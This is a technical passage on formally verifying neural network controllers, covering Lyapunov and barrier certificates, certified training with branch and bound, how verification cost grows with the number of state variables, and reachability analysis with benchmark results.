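A controller can satisfy the inequality everywhere and still take hours to verify. Take a system with one variable in which each step multiplies $x$ by a factor $r$ between 0 and 1, again with $V(x) = x^2$. For positive states between $a$ and $b$, interval bounds give

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \;\le\; r^2 b^2 - a^2$$

which proves a decrease only if $b \le a/r$. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 then takes 7 boxes if $r = 0.5$, 44 if $r = 0.9$ and 459 if $r = 0.99$. None of these controllers has a counterexample, so counterexample-guided training would accept any of them. Linear bounds would need fewer boxes, but still more of them for the slower controllers.

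The boxes also must shrink in proportion to their distance from the target, so no finite number of boxes can reach the target. Chang and colleagues leave out a small ball around it. Wu and colleagues prove only that the system reaches such a ball, and that it ends up as close to the target as desired if the ball is small enough. According to Li and colleagues, the 2024 method of Yang and colleagues leaves out a small box. Li and colleagues instead prove that the excluded set is forward invariant, so a system that enters it stays there.

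For the final check, α,β-CROWN treats the plant, the controller and $V$ as one chain of simple operations, and encloses each operation between lines as it would a neuron. It can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). Even so, the six-variable drone controller of Yang and colleagues took 1.1 hours to verify and the lidar version took 8.9 hours, although the controllers had only two layers of eight neurons.

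### Training on boxes instead of points

CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss. The name stands for certified training with branch and bound. It measures the violation at a state $x$, whose next state is $x'$, by

$$g(x) = \min\Big\{\rho - V(x),\;\; \big[V(x') - (1-\kappa)V(x)\big]_+ + h(x')\Big\}$$

where $[a]_+$ means $\max(a, 0)$ and $h(x')$ is the total distance by which the next state overshoots the walls of $B$. If $V(x) \ge \rho$, the state is outside the region and $g$ is at most zero. Inside the region, $g$ is zero only if $V$ falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box.

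Because a single bound over the whole of $B$ would be far too loose, CT-BaB uses a training set of non-overlapping boxes $B_1, \dots, B_N$ that together fill $B$. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\big[\bar g(B_k) + \epsilon\big]_+ + \lambda\,\big[g(a_k) + \epsilon\big]_+\Big) + L_{\text{region}}$$

Here $\bar g(B_k)$ is a certified upper bound on the violation anywhere in the box. The method computes it with the same mix of intervals and linear bounds as CROWN-IBP. The state $a_k$ is the worst one that a ten-step gradient search finds in the box. The term for this state has a weight $\lambda$ of only 0.0001, but it helps remove real counterexamples early. The margin $\epsilon$ is also 0.0001. The term $L_{\text{region}}$ keeps the region from shrinking.

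The boxes change during training:

1. A coarse grid divides $B$ into boxes, about 46,000 for the six-variable drone.
2. Training lowers the loss on batches of 30,000 boxes.
3. After each pass through the data, the method halves every box whose bound is still positive. It tries each state variable in turn and cuts along the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
4. When training ends, α,β-CROWN loads the boxes and continues splitting those that still lack a proof.

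A fine uniform grid would waste most of its boxes on easy parts of the state space. Splitting only the boxes where the bound fails puts small boxes where they help, although a change in the weights can invalidate an earlier proof and force another split. Training can lower a positive bound by changing the controller, reshaping $V$ or making the networks easier to bound. Counterexample-guided training does not optimize for networks that are easier to bound, because its loss does not measure how loose the bounds are.

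Starting the verifier from the training boxes matters as much as the loss. By default, the verifier would start again from the whole of $B$ and probably split it differently. For the six-variable drone, using the training boxes reduced verification time from 144 seconds to 49. For the lidar drone, verification took 0.8 hours with the boxes and was still unfinished after 12 hours without them.

### What the proofs cost

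The table gives the results of Shi and colleagues, with each region as a share of the volume of its box. PVTOL is a model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. Both drones move only in a vertical plane, so they are simpler than the twelve-variable quadrotor described earlier.

| System | State variables | Boxes after training | Boxes already proved | Further subproblems | Training | Verification | Region's share of box |
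|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 69,000 | 99.9993% | 12 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 17,940 | 49 min | 2.7 s | 8.4% |
| PVTOL | 6 | 19 million | 95.6% | 41 million | 1 h | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Drone | 6 | 29 million | 95.6% | 154 million | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 20 million | 94.0% | 2.7 billion | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

All of these networks are tiny, and every hidden layer of a controller has eight neurons. The last four systems use two-layer controllers and a quadratic $V$, and the lidar drone adds an estimator network of the same size as its controller. Only the pendulum's $V$ is a network, with hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons. The number of boxes depends on the state space rather than the size of the networks.

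Most of the verifier's work is on the last few per cent of boxes, those left unproved after training. Each of these boxes needed about 120 further subproblems on average for the six-variable drone and more than 2,000 for the lidar drone.

Compared with the controllers of Yang and colleagues, verification fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds for the six-variable drone and from 8.9 hours to 0.8 for the lidar drone. The proved regions were also larger, by factors of 16 and 164 in volume. But much of the computation has moved into training:

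| System | Method | Training | Verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Yang and colleagues | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h |
| Drone | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h |
| Drone with lidar | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h |
| Drone with lidar | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h |

For the six-variable drone, CT-BaB takes longer overall but produces a larger region. For the lidar drone, it takes less than a third of the total time. An engineer who tries many settings must train with each one but needs to verify only the promising results, so these totals probably understate how much slow training matters in practice.

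Training doesn't always succeed, either. Li and colleagues ran an earlier version of CT-BaB five times on each system with different random seeds. It produced a verified controller in four runs for the six-variable drone but only one for the cart-pole. The size of the drone's region also varied a lot, with a mean of 44.5 and a standard deviation of 18.4. Shi and colleagues report 54.4 in the same units. In Li and colleagues' tests, the older method of Yang and colleagues succeeded on the drone every time, but with a much smaller region of 2.3.

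### How much of the box a proof covers

A drone that starts at a random state in its box has about a 1% chance of being in the proved region, or about 0.1% with lidar. Shi and colleagues had set the region term's target to 10% in both cases.

These regions are wider than their shares of the volume suggest. In six dimensions, a region with 1% of a box's volume is as large as a box 46% as wide in every direction. In eight dimensions, a region with 0.11% of the volume is as large as a box 43% as wide. A quadratic $V$ also gives regions shaped like ellipsoids, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box with its axes along the sides fills only 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. Both regions have the volume of such an ellipsoid shrunk to about 71% of its width. The gains over earlier work are also more modest when measured by width. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times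 the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide.

The size of the boxes also limits how useful the proofs are. The lidar drone's box covers only heights within 10 centimetres of its cruising height and vertical speeds of at most 0.2 metres per second. A gust that pushed the drone 15 centimetres above or below that height would take it outside the guarantee.

With the full state available, the drone could check whether the stability proof covers it by evaluating $V(x)$, which takes only a few multiplications. The lidar drone can't check this directly because its $V$ depends on the estimation error, which is unknown. Someone would have to establish separately that the error is small enough at the start.

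A state outside the region may still be safe. Li and colleagues let the box grow during training, and for the six-variable drone they found a region more than 1,000 times larger than CT-BaB's entire box. They couldn't prove convergence from every state in it, but a strong gradient search found no violations, and simulated runs that started there reached the target. This suggests that controllers can often stabilise far more states than current methods can verify.

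### What blocks more variables

Shi and colleagues say they considered only systems with few variables, as did earlier work on the same problem. More training may help if verification fails, but they warn that fundamental obstacles may arise when there are too many variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, a November 2026 paper on discrete-time systems, also leaves systems with more variables to future work.

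In the two-stage method of Li and colleagues, verification quickly falls behind training as systems grow. They train in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound products of derivatives, and linear bounds on these products are loose. Their cart-pole proof took about 21 hours. For the six-variable drone, they spent 58 hours proving only that one set is forward invariant, which doesn't show that the drone settles at its target. On a drone with twelve variables, more than a million simulated runs converged, but a longer gradient search could often still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Such a violation rules out a proof with that Lyapunov function $V$, though the drone may still be stable.

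Training can handle systems with more variables if the guarantee only has to hold while the system stays inside the certified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a ten-variable quadrotor in less than ten minutes. Their method bounds a matrix that describes how neighbouring trajectories move relative to each other, then checks 1,024 extreme cases of that matrix. This certifies a whole box of states without splitting it into smaller boxes.

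Shi and colleagues suggest that training could split on the network's activations as well as on the state, to extend full stability proofs to systems with more variables. The six-variable drone's controller has at most 16 hidden neurons, so fixing each as on or off gives at most 65,536 combinations, compared with the 154 million subproblems the verifier visited. In each combination, the controller is linear apart from the limits on its commands.

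That would remove only part of the difficulty. The drone's equations contain sines and cosines, and $V$ is quadratic, so the inequality stays nonlinear even when every neuron is fixed. The verifier would still have to divide the state space finely enough for linear bounds to fit the curves closely. The drone stability problems in the verification competition avoid the sines and cosines. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers trained the controller and $V$ with CT-BaB but replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network. Splitting neurons can then handle the plant too, but any proof applies to the network's approximation of the drone.

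## How the cost grows with the number of state variables

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. CT-BaB ended training on the six-variable drone with 29 million boxes, although the controller had only 16 hidden neurons. Most methods that train controllers or certificates with a full proof have handled at most eight variables. A few have handled many more, but they rely on special structure in the plant or prove a weaker guarantee.

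### Counting cells

If a verifier divides the range of each state variable into $k$ equal intervals, $d$ variables give $k^d$ cells. With ten intervals per variable, a two-variable pendulum has 100 cells, a six-variable drone has a million, and a twelve-variable drone has a trillion. At a million cells per second, the verifier needs about 12 days to check a trillion cells, and it may have to repeat the check after every training step because the weights change.

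How large $k$ has to be depends on the bounds. Let every variable range over an interval of length 1, and suppose the specification holds everywhere with a margin $m$. On a cell of width $w$, interval bounds exceed the true maximum by roughly $Cw$, where $C$ depends on the network and the plant. The proof succeeds on every cell once $Cw \le m$, which takes $C/m$ intervals per variable and

$$N = \left(\frac{C}{m}\right)^{d}$$

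cells in total. For smooth functions, the error of linear bounds shrinks with $w^2$ instead of $w$, which reduces the count to roughly $(C/m)^{d/2}$. If $C/m$ is 100 in both cases, six variables take a trillion cells with interval bounds and a million with linear ones. Better bounds can therefore double the number of variables within reach, but every further variable still multiplies the count. Training helps by raising the margin. With linear bounds and six variables, doubling $m$ cuts the number of cells by a factor of eight.

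### Splitting only where it helps

CT-BaB splits only the boxes whose bounds fail, and some methods also merge neighbouring cells that pass easily. Both techniques greatly reduce the number of cells, because a specification often holds with a wide margin over most of the state space.

However, the difficult cells often lie along a surface, such as the edge of the region that a certificate covers. If a slanted surface crosses the whole box of $d$ state variables, its projection onto one face of the box covers that entire face. If the cells along the surface can be at most $1/k$ of the box's width in each variable, each cell's projection covers at most $1/k^{d-1}$ of the face, so covering the surface takes at least $k^{d-1}$ cells. With six variables and ten intervals per variable, that is 100,000 cells instead of the million in a uniform grid, so adaptive splitting saves about as much as removing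 one variable would.

### A certificate for systems with random disturbances

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, measured this growth on plants with random disturbances. They describe such a plant by a stochastic differential equation:

$$dx = f(x,u)\,dt + g(x)\,dw$$

Here $f$ gives the average motion, $g$ gives the strength of the noise, and $w$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Noise can occasionally push the state almost anywhere, so the specification sets a minimum probability, such as 95%, that the system reaches a goal set before it enters an unsafe set.

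The certificate is a function $V$ that satisfies four conditions:

- $V \ge 0$ everywhere in the state box.
- $V \le 1$ on the starting set.
- $V \ge \beta$ on the unsafe set.
- $\mathcal{G}[V] < 0$ everywhere outside the goal and unsafe sets.

$\mathcal{G}[V]$ is the average rate at which $V$ changes. With one state variable,

$$\mathcal{G}[V] = f\,V' + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g^2\,V''$$

The second term is there because random steps up and down don't cancel when $V$ is curved. Since $V$ starts at 1 or below and falls on average, its average at the end of a run is at most 1. If a share $q$ of runs ended in the unsafe set, that average would be at least $q\beta$, so $q$ can't exceed $1/\beta$. The other runs reach the goal, because $V$ is never negative and can't fall forever. Setting $\beta = 20$ gives the 95%.

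To train $V$, the method divides the state box into cells $q$ and computes a lower bound $\underline V(q)$ and upper bounds $\overline V(q)$ and $\overline{\mathcal G}(q)$ on each. The loss adds up every violation that these bounds allow:

$$L = \sum_{q}[-\underline V(q)]_+ + \sum_{q \in Q_{\text{start}}}[\overline V(q) - 1]_+ + \sum_{q \in Q_{\text{unsafe}}}[\beta - \underline V(q)]_+ + \sum_{q \in Q_{\text{rest}}}[\overline{\mathcal G}(q) + \epsilon]_+$$

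Each sum covers the cells that touch its set, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. No term can be negative, so a loss of zero means that all four conditions hold on every cell. The certificate is then valid without a separate verification step. Kong and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, a fine enough partition brings its loss to zero. The theorem doesn't give the number of cells required.

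At regular intervals, the method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass by a wide margin. The margin matters because merging cells that only just pass can undo much of the training.

The main benchmark can have any number of state variables, with linear average motion and noise proportional to the state. The controller is fixed at $u = -x$, so only the certificate needs training. The third column gives the number of intervals per variable in a uniform grid with the same number of cells.

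| State variables | Cells | Equivalent intervals per variable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 25 | 14 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 19 | 11 min |
| 4 | 61,228 | 16 | 71 min |
| 5 | 342,208 | 13 | 32 h |

An earlier method, which verifies the certificate only after training, used 92,911 cells for two variables and ran out of memory at three. Adaptive training does much better, and its equivalent grid gets coarser as variables are added. But the total number of cells still rises by factors of 12, 8 and 6 as the number of variables goes from two to five. The larger problems are also easier in some respects, since the unsafe box fills 10% of the state space with two variables and only 0.01% with five, and the certificates for four and five variables have a smaller second layer. If every further variable multiplied the number of cells by only 5.6, ten variables would need about 1.9 billion cells. At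 the five-variable run's time per cell, training would take about 20 years.

Training time and cell count can differ greatly between systems with the same number of state variables. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together for systems with two or three variables. One was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, whose state consists of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. The aircraft had to move from near-hover to forward flight. Training used 167,411 cells and took about 23 hours, which is 23 times as many cells and 128 times as long as the three-variable benchmark. The aerodynamic forces are strongly nonlinear, and the bounds also had to cover a neural controller with 64 hidden neurons.

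### Sampling states instead of covering them

For systems with more variables, Kong and colleagues drop the partition and check the four conditions at randomly drawn states. They first train $V$ in the ordinary way, then freeze every layer except the last. Both $V$ and $\mathcal{G}[V]$ are linear in the last layer's weights, so each sampled state adds a few linear inequalities. A linear program then finds weights that satisfy all of them and make $\beta$ as large as possible. This step was needed in every test, because the networks from ordinary training alone broke a condition on at least one sample.

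The result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee: with a stated confidence, the conditions fail on at most a stated small share of states. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables. In a linear program with $p$ unknowns, at most $p$ of the samples typically determine the solution, so removing any other sample leaves it unchanged. If we draw one more state after the first $N$, all $N+1$ states are equally likely to be among those that determine the solution, so the new state breaks a condition with a probability of at most $p/(N+1)$ on average. For the ten-variable benchmark, $p$ is 66 (64 weights, a constant and $\beta$), and a million samples give a bound of about $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$. Raising the confidence to $1 - 10^{-9}$ roughly doubles the bound, to $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$. The run took about 94 seconds on a single processor thread.

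This is a much weaker claim than a proof, because trajectories may still enter the states where the conditions fail. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of a box's volume is 41% as wide as the box in every direction. The benchmark's goal set is 25% as wide as the box, so the failing states could surround it, and every successful run would have to pass through them. $V$ might rise on average in those states, and then the argument that limits the share of unsafe runs would not apply. The certificate establishes a success probability of 0.999994 for this system only if the conditions also hold in the states that the guarantee does not cover.

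The 0.013% also depends on how the states were sampled. The starting, goal and unsafe sets each supplied 10% of the samples, and the other 70% came from elsewhere. If all the failures were in the starting set, the failure rate there could be 0.13%.

### Checking faces instead of cells

Dividing each axis of an $n$-dimensional box into $k$ intervals gives $k^n$ cells, but the box has only $2n$ faces. If the state's velocity points inwards everywhere on every face, no trajectory can leave, and the box is forward invariant. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, bound the velocity over each face as a whole and train the controller until the bounds guarantee that the velocity points inwards on every face.

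Plain boxes don't work for most machines. Take a cart with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and a force $u$ that sets its acceleration. At the corner where both position and velocity are at their maximum, the position keeps rising whatever the force. Slanted faces solve this. With the controller $u = -2x_1 - 3x_2$, define $y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Then

$$\dot y_1 = -y_1, \qquad \dot y_2 = -2y_2$$

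On the face $y_1 = 1/2$, the velocity of $y_1$ is $-1/2$, which points inwards. The velocity also points inwards on the other three faces. The parallelogram in which $y_1$ and $y_2$ both lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ is therefore forward invariant. The method also allows polytopes (shapes with flat faces) with more pairs of faces than the system has variables.

The largest test was a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, where all the vehicles shared one controller network. Training took 7 seconds for 8 variables and 1,040 seconds for 56. Training time grew faster than the square of the number of variables but slower than the cube, far below the exponential growth of a grid.

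The drawback is that each bound has to hold over a face spanning the full width of the polytope, so it is loose unless the region is small or the system is nearly linear. On a segway model with three variables, training and setup took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for a method that samples the boundary of the region, but the certified region had about a hundredth of the volume, making it roughly a fifth as wide. The number of checks also still grew exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. To allow for errors of 2% in eleven physical parameters, Harapanahalli and Coogan split each parameter's range in two, which gave $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations to check.

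The engineer has to choose the polytope before training starts. The platoon is also an easy case because each vehicle has simple dynamics, the vehicles affect each other only through their controllers, and the training objective covered only invariance.

### Splitting only some of the variables

If only a few variables make the bounds loose, a method can split the ranges of those variables and leave the others whole. Harapanahalli and colleagues did this for a ten-variable quadrotor, with a certificate that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. The quadrotor's accelerations depend on the thrust and on sines and cosines of two tilt angles, but not on position, velocity or heading. Splitting each tilt angle into ten intervals gave 100 cells, whereas splitting all ten variables this way would have given ten billion.

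In each cell, a ten-by-ten matrix describes how the gap between two neighbouring trajectories changes, and bound propagation gives an interval for every entry. The gap shrinks if the largest growth rate is negative for every matrix within these intervals. Checking every combination of interval endpoints would require testing $2^{100}$ matrices, or about $10^{30}$. A matrix theorem reduces this to the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases mentioned earlier. The number of cases still doubles with each added variable, so each cell would need about a million cases for 20 variables and about a billion for 30.

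Rewriting a formula so that fewer quantities are repeated can also reduce the number of splits, because interval bounds are looser when the same quantity appears more than once. In a one-variable example, the standard formula gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which was too wide for a proof. An equivalent formula with fewer repeated quantities gave −5 to 0, which was narrow enough.

The proof does not limit the size of the commands. In simulation, some trajectories left the certified region, but the controller brought them back.

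### Barrier functions

A barrier certificate proves safety without proving that the system settles anywhere. It is a function $B$ that is positive on unsafe states, zero or negative on starting states, and falling along every trajectory wherever $B = 0$. A trajectory would have to cross $B = 0$ upwards to become unsafe, and the last condition rules that out.

Only that last condition involves the plant's motion, and it applies on a surface instead of throughout the state space. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) therefore split the state space only to enclose this surface, and discard boxes that provably contain no point of it. As with Kong and colleagues' certificates, a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. By the earlier count, enclosing the surface still takes about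 $k^{d-1}$ cells if they all have to be small.

A control barrier function applies to systems whose controller has not been fixed. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive on the safe set, and at every state in that set, some available command must keep $h$ from falling faster than a set rate, which shrinks to zero at the set's boundary. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, check this condition every 20 passes through the training data by branch and bound, which splits the state space into smaller and smaller boxes. When a box still fails at the minimum size, they add its centre to the training data. They verified a function for a pendulum with two state variables. They also used a much larger network for a robot with four, but report no verification results for it. They say that memory and time still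 grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Much of the difficulty comes from bounding the network's gradient, which the barrier condition multiplies by the plant's velocity. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends linear bounds to gradients and to these products, so larger networks can be verified.

### Hamilton–Jacobi value functions

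Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes how close each state will eventually come to breaking a constraint. If the constraint is $h(x) \le 0$, the value of a state is the worst value of $h$ on the trajectory that starts there:

$$V(x) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(x_t) = \max\{h(x),\, V(f(x))\}$$

where $f$ is the closed loop's next-state function. Every state with $V(x) \le 0$ is safe for all time. Classical methods compute $V$ on a grid, and a finer grid quickly becomes slow. In Wang and colleagues' pendulum tests, making the grid four times finer in both directions raised the time from 5 to 104 seconds.

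*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to approximate $V$. The network doesn't have to satisfy the equation exactly, but a mixed-integer program must prove that, for every state with $V(x) \le 0$, $h(x) \le 0$ and the next state's value is also at most zero. The first condition ensures that every state in the region is safe, and the second makes the region forward invariant.

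The solver splits neurons instead of the state space, so verification time doesn't simply rise with the number of variables. The final proof took 5.5 seconds for a robot arm with six variables and linear dynamics, but 171.5 seconds for a nonlinear cart-pole with four. A five-variable robot dog took 312 seconds. The time depended mainly on how many linear pieces the networks had. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore penalise networks in which nearby states activate different neurons. For a four-variable quadrotor, the penalty cut verification time from more than two hours to 2.9 seconds.

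Extra variables still made training harder, because counterexamples became rare and hard to find. Correcting the network took 28.5 seconds for the two-variable cart and 854 seconds for the arm, which needed 15 verification attempts. The safe region also tended to shrink. For the arm, it disappeared until the training loss rewarded adding safe states that enter the region in one step. The final region contained about 40% of the states from which simulated runs stayed safe.

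All nine test problems used controllers fixed in advance. As in the 2021 work of Dai and colleagues, small networks replaced the nonlinear plants, and the proofs don't cover the difference between the networks and the plants. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) speeds up training by using whole unsafe regions as counterexamples instead of single states, but leaves systems with many variables to future work.

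For each method, the table gives the largest system with a reported guarantee. The time for the robot arm excludes the initial training of its value network.

| Method | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, Kong and colleagues | 5 | 80 (certificate) | 32 h | fixed controller |
| Cells, Kong and colleagues | 3 | 128 (certificate), 64 (controller) | 23 h | few variables |
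| Sampling, Kong and colleagues | 10 | 128 (certificate) | 94 s | statistical guarantee |
| Polytope faces, Harapanahalli and Coogan | 56 | 96 (controller) | 25 min | small region, chosen in advance |
| Contraction, Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | 64 (metric), 64 (controller) | 11 min | valid only inside the region |
| Barrier function, Wang and colleagues | 2 | 36 (barrier function) | 20 min | few variables |
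| Value function, Yang, Hu and colleagues | 6 | 64 (value function) | 14 min | fixed controller, piecewise linear model |

### When the worst case is always a corner

Certificates for thousands of state variables exist for a special class of plants, called monotone, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In a simple traffic model, for example, more cars on one road now never mean fewer cars anywhere later. If adding cars to an unsafe state also always leaves it unsafe, the worst state in a cell is the corner with the most cars on every road, so checking that corner covers the whole cell.

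Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, prove that a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. They train neural networks that are monotone by design. Under mild assumptions about the partition, the number of simulator runs they need grows in proportion to the number of state variables. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

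Most vehicles don't fit these assumptions. If a controller pushes a cart back harder the further it strays, a higher position leads to a lower velocity, which breaks monotonicity. Obstacles break the other assumption, because a car can be safe on the far side of one. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. Harapanahalli and Coogan's method does this by tracking the lower and upper limits of each variable separately. But each state of the larger system then describes a box of original states, so the bounds are loose again.

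## Proving safety over time in the closed loop

A certificate can cover unlimited time, but it requires finding a function that meets its conditions throughout a region. Reachability analysis avoids that search. It computes the set of possible states forward in time and checks that the set never includes an unsafe state. It handles obstacles and deadlines directly, and it has produced proofs for drones with twelve state variables. However, the guarantee ends at the last step computed, and each step can enlarge the computed set beyond the states the system can actually reach.

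### One control period at a time

Most digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold each command until the next reading. One round of the analysis covers one such control period:

1. Enclose all the commands that the network can give for the current set of states.
2. Enclose all the states that the plant can pass through during the period.
3. Check those states against the specification.
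4. Start the next round from the set of states at the end of the period.

An early version, *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018), combined bounds on a network's output with existing methods for plants described by differential equations. It claimed safety for its example only between times 0 and 10.

The second step is difficult because most such equations have no exact solution. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, divide the control period into shorter steps and approximate the solution in each by a polynomial. An interval around the polynomial has to cover the error. To check that it is wide enough, they substitute the polynomial and the interval into the right-hand side of

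$$x(\tau) = x(0) + \int_0^{\tau} f(x(s), u)\,ds$$

If the result lies inside the enclosure they started with, so does the true solution. Otherwise they widen the enclosure and try again. The final enclosure covers every moment of the period, whereas the proof for Chung and Kousik's cart covered only the sampled instants.

### How boxes grow

The simplest analysis stores a box, which loses the link between the state and the command, just as intervals lost the link between the two neurons in the earlier example. Suppose $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and the controller $u_t = -x_t/2$ halves the deviation each step. If $x_t$ lies between −1 and 1, then $u_t$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges as if they were unrelated gives −1.5 to 1.5 for $x_{t+1}$. After ten steps, the computed range is 58 times as wide as at the start, although the true range is 1,024 times narrower.

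A box also loses the links between state variables. Take a plant and controller that together turn the state by 10 degrees around the target and shrink its distance by 10% at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,R\,x_t, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 10^\circ & -\sin 10^\circ \\ \sin 10^\circ & \cos 10^\circ \end{pmatrix}$$

The system starts in the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step, the true set is a smaller, tilted square. The upright box around it extends to $0.9(\cos 10^\circ + \sin 10^\circ) \approx 1.043$, so the box is larger than the original square. The next step turns the whole box, including the corners that no real trajectory can reach, and encloses it again. After 50 steps the box extends to about 8, which makes the system look unstable even though it is stable and every true state is within 0.008 of the target.

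This is the wrapping effect, and shorter steps can make it worse. Without the shrinking, a full turn widens the box by a factor of 16 in 8 steps of 45 degrees, about 200 in 36 steps, and about 480 in 360 steps. A controller that acts more often can therefore be harder to verify over the same period.

### Keeping track of dependencies

A Taylor model avoids much of this growth by storing each state as a function of the starting state $z$. In its linear form,

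$$x_t \in c + A z + I$$

where $c$ is a constant, the matrix $A$ records how the current state depends on the starting state, and the interval $I$ covers everything else. In the rotating example $A$ is $(0.9R)^t$ and $I$ is zero, so the description stays exact. The analysis computes a box only to check the specification, and never feeds it into the next step.

Nonlinear plants and networks add error to $I$ at every step. Because $I$ is itself a box, these errors compound, although the linear part delays the growth. If each step of the rotating example added an error of 0.001, $I$ would extend to about 0.17 after 50 steps and about 99 after 200.

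A zonotope can store each new error as separate generators, which then turn and shrink with the rest of the set. The total error in the example would stay below 0.015 no matter how long the run lasted. But every step would add two generators, so a program eventually has to merge some, which makes the set looser.

Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, also allow products of the coefficients. They can represent the curve of points $(a, a^2)$ for $a$ between −1 and 1 exactly, while an ordinary zonotope containing the curve must also include points off it. This helps when the plant's equations multiply state variables.

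The bounds on the network's output must also preserve its dependence on the state. CROWN normally bounds the output between two linear functions of the state with different slopes. Shen and Chou force the slopes to be equal, which makes the gap between the two functions constant, so the output is again a linear part plus an interval. The plant calculation can then account for the command opposing the deviation. For $n$ state variables, this representation needs about $n^2$ numbers, compared with about $n^3$ for a full quadratic one.

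Another remedy is to bound several time steps in one calculation, without enclosing the intermediate sets. Rober (2025) explains in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* that calculations over many steps are tighter but take much longer, and that splitting the starting set scales poorly with the number of state variables. Rober's method, CARV, uses the constraints to decide where to refine, and limits how many steps any one calculation can span. It verified a quadrotor with six state variables in 32.5 seconds. Splitting the starting set and bounding the whole run at once both failed on the quadrotor, and a method with a fixed schedule took 35.4 seconds without finding a proof.

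### Four programs on twelve problems

Sasaki and colleagues report a 2026 competition that shows what these techniques can do with finished controllers. The table lists its twelve problems, with a dash where the organisers give no layer sizes. Widths are in each model's units.

| Problem | Hidden layers | State variables | Width of the starting set | Time | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
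| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 6 | 20 and 1 in positions, 0.2 in speeds | 5 s | 50 |
| TORA (cart on a spring) | 3 × 20 for two of three controllers | 4 | 0.02 to 0.1 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 |
| Unicycle-model car | 1 × 500 | 4 | 0.05 in position, 0.01 in heading and speed | 10 s | 50 |
| VerticalCAS | nine networks of 5 × 20 | 3, plus the last advisory | 4 feet of altitude | 10 s | 10 |
| Single pendulum | – | 2 | 0.175 and 0.2 | 1 s | 20 |
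| Double pendulum | – | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 |
| Airplane | – | 12 | 1 in six variables | 2 s | 20 |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 6 | 0.01 | 3 s | 30 |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 0.8 in six variables | 5 s | 50 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 4 | 36 in position, 0.56 in velocity | 40 s | 40 |
| Navigation | 2 × 64 | 4 | 0.2 in position | 6 s | 30 |
| Cart-pole | – | 4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10 s | 500 |

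CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach attempted most of the problems. Immrax, which propagates intervals and polytopes very quickly, has results for five. In the next table, numbers are proof times in seconds, "unsafe" means the program found a violation, and a dash means no reported result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
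| TORA, stay within limits | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| TORA, reach a target (two controllers) | 2.4, 4.7 | 5.9, 7.1 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.15 |
| Unicycle-model car | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.65 | unsafe | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | unknown | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | unsafe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| Airplane | unsafe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
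| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | conflicting | 7.2 |
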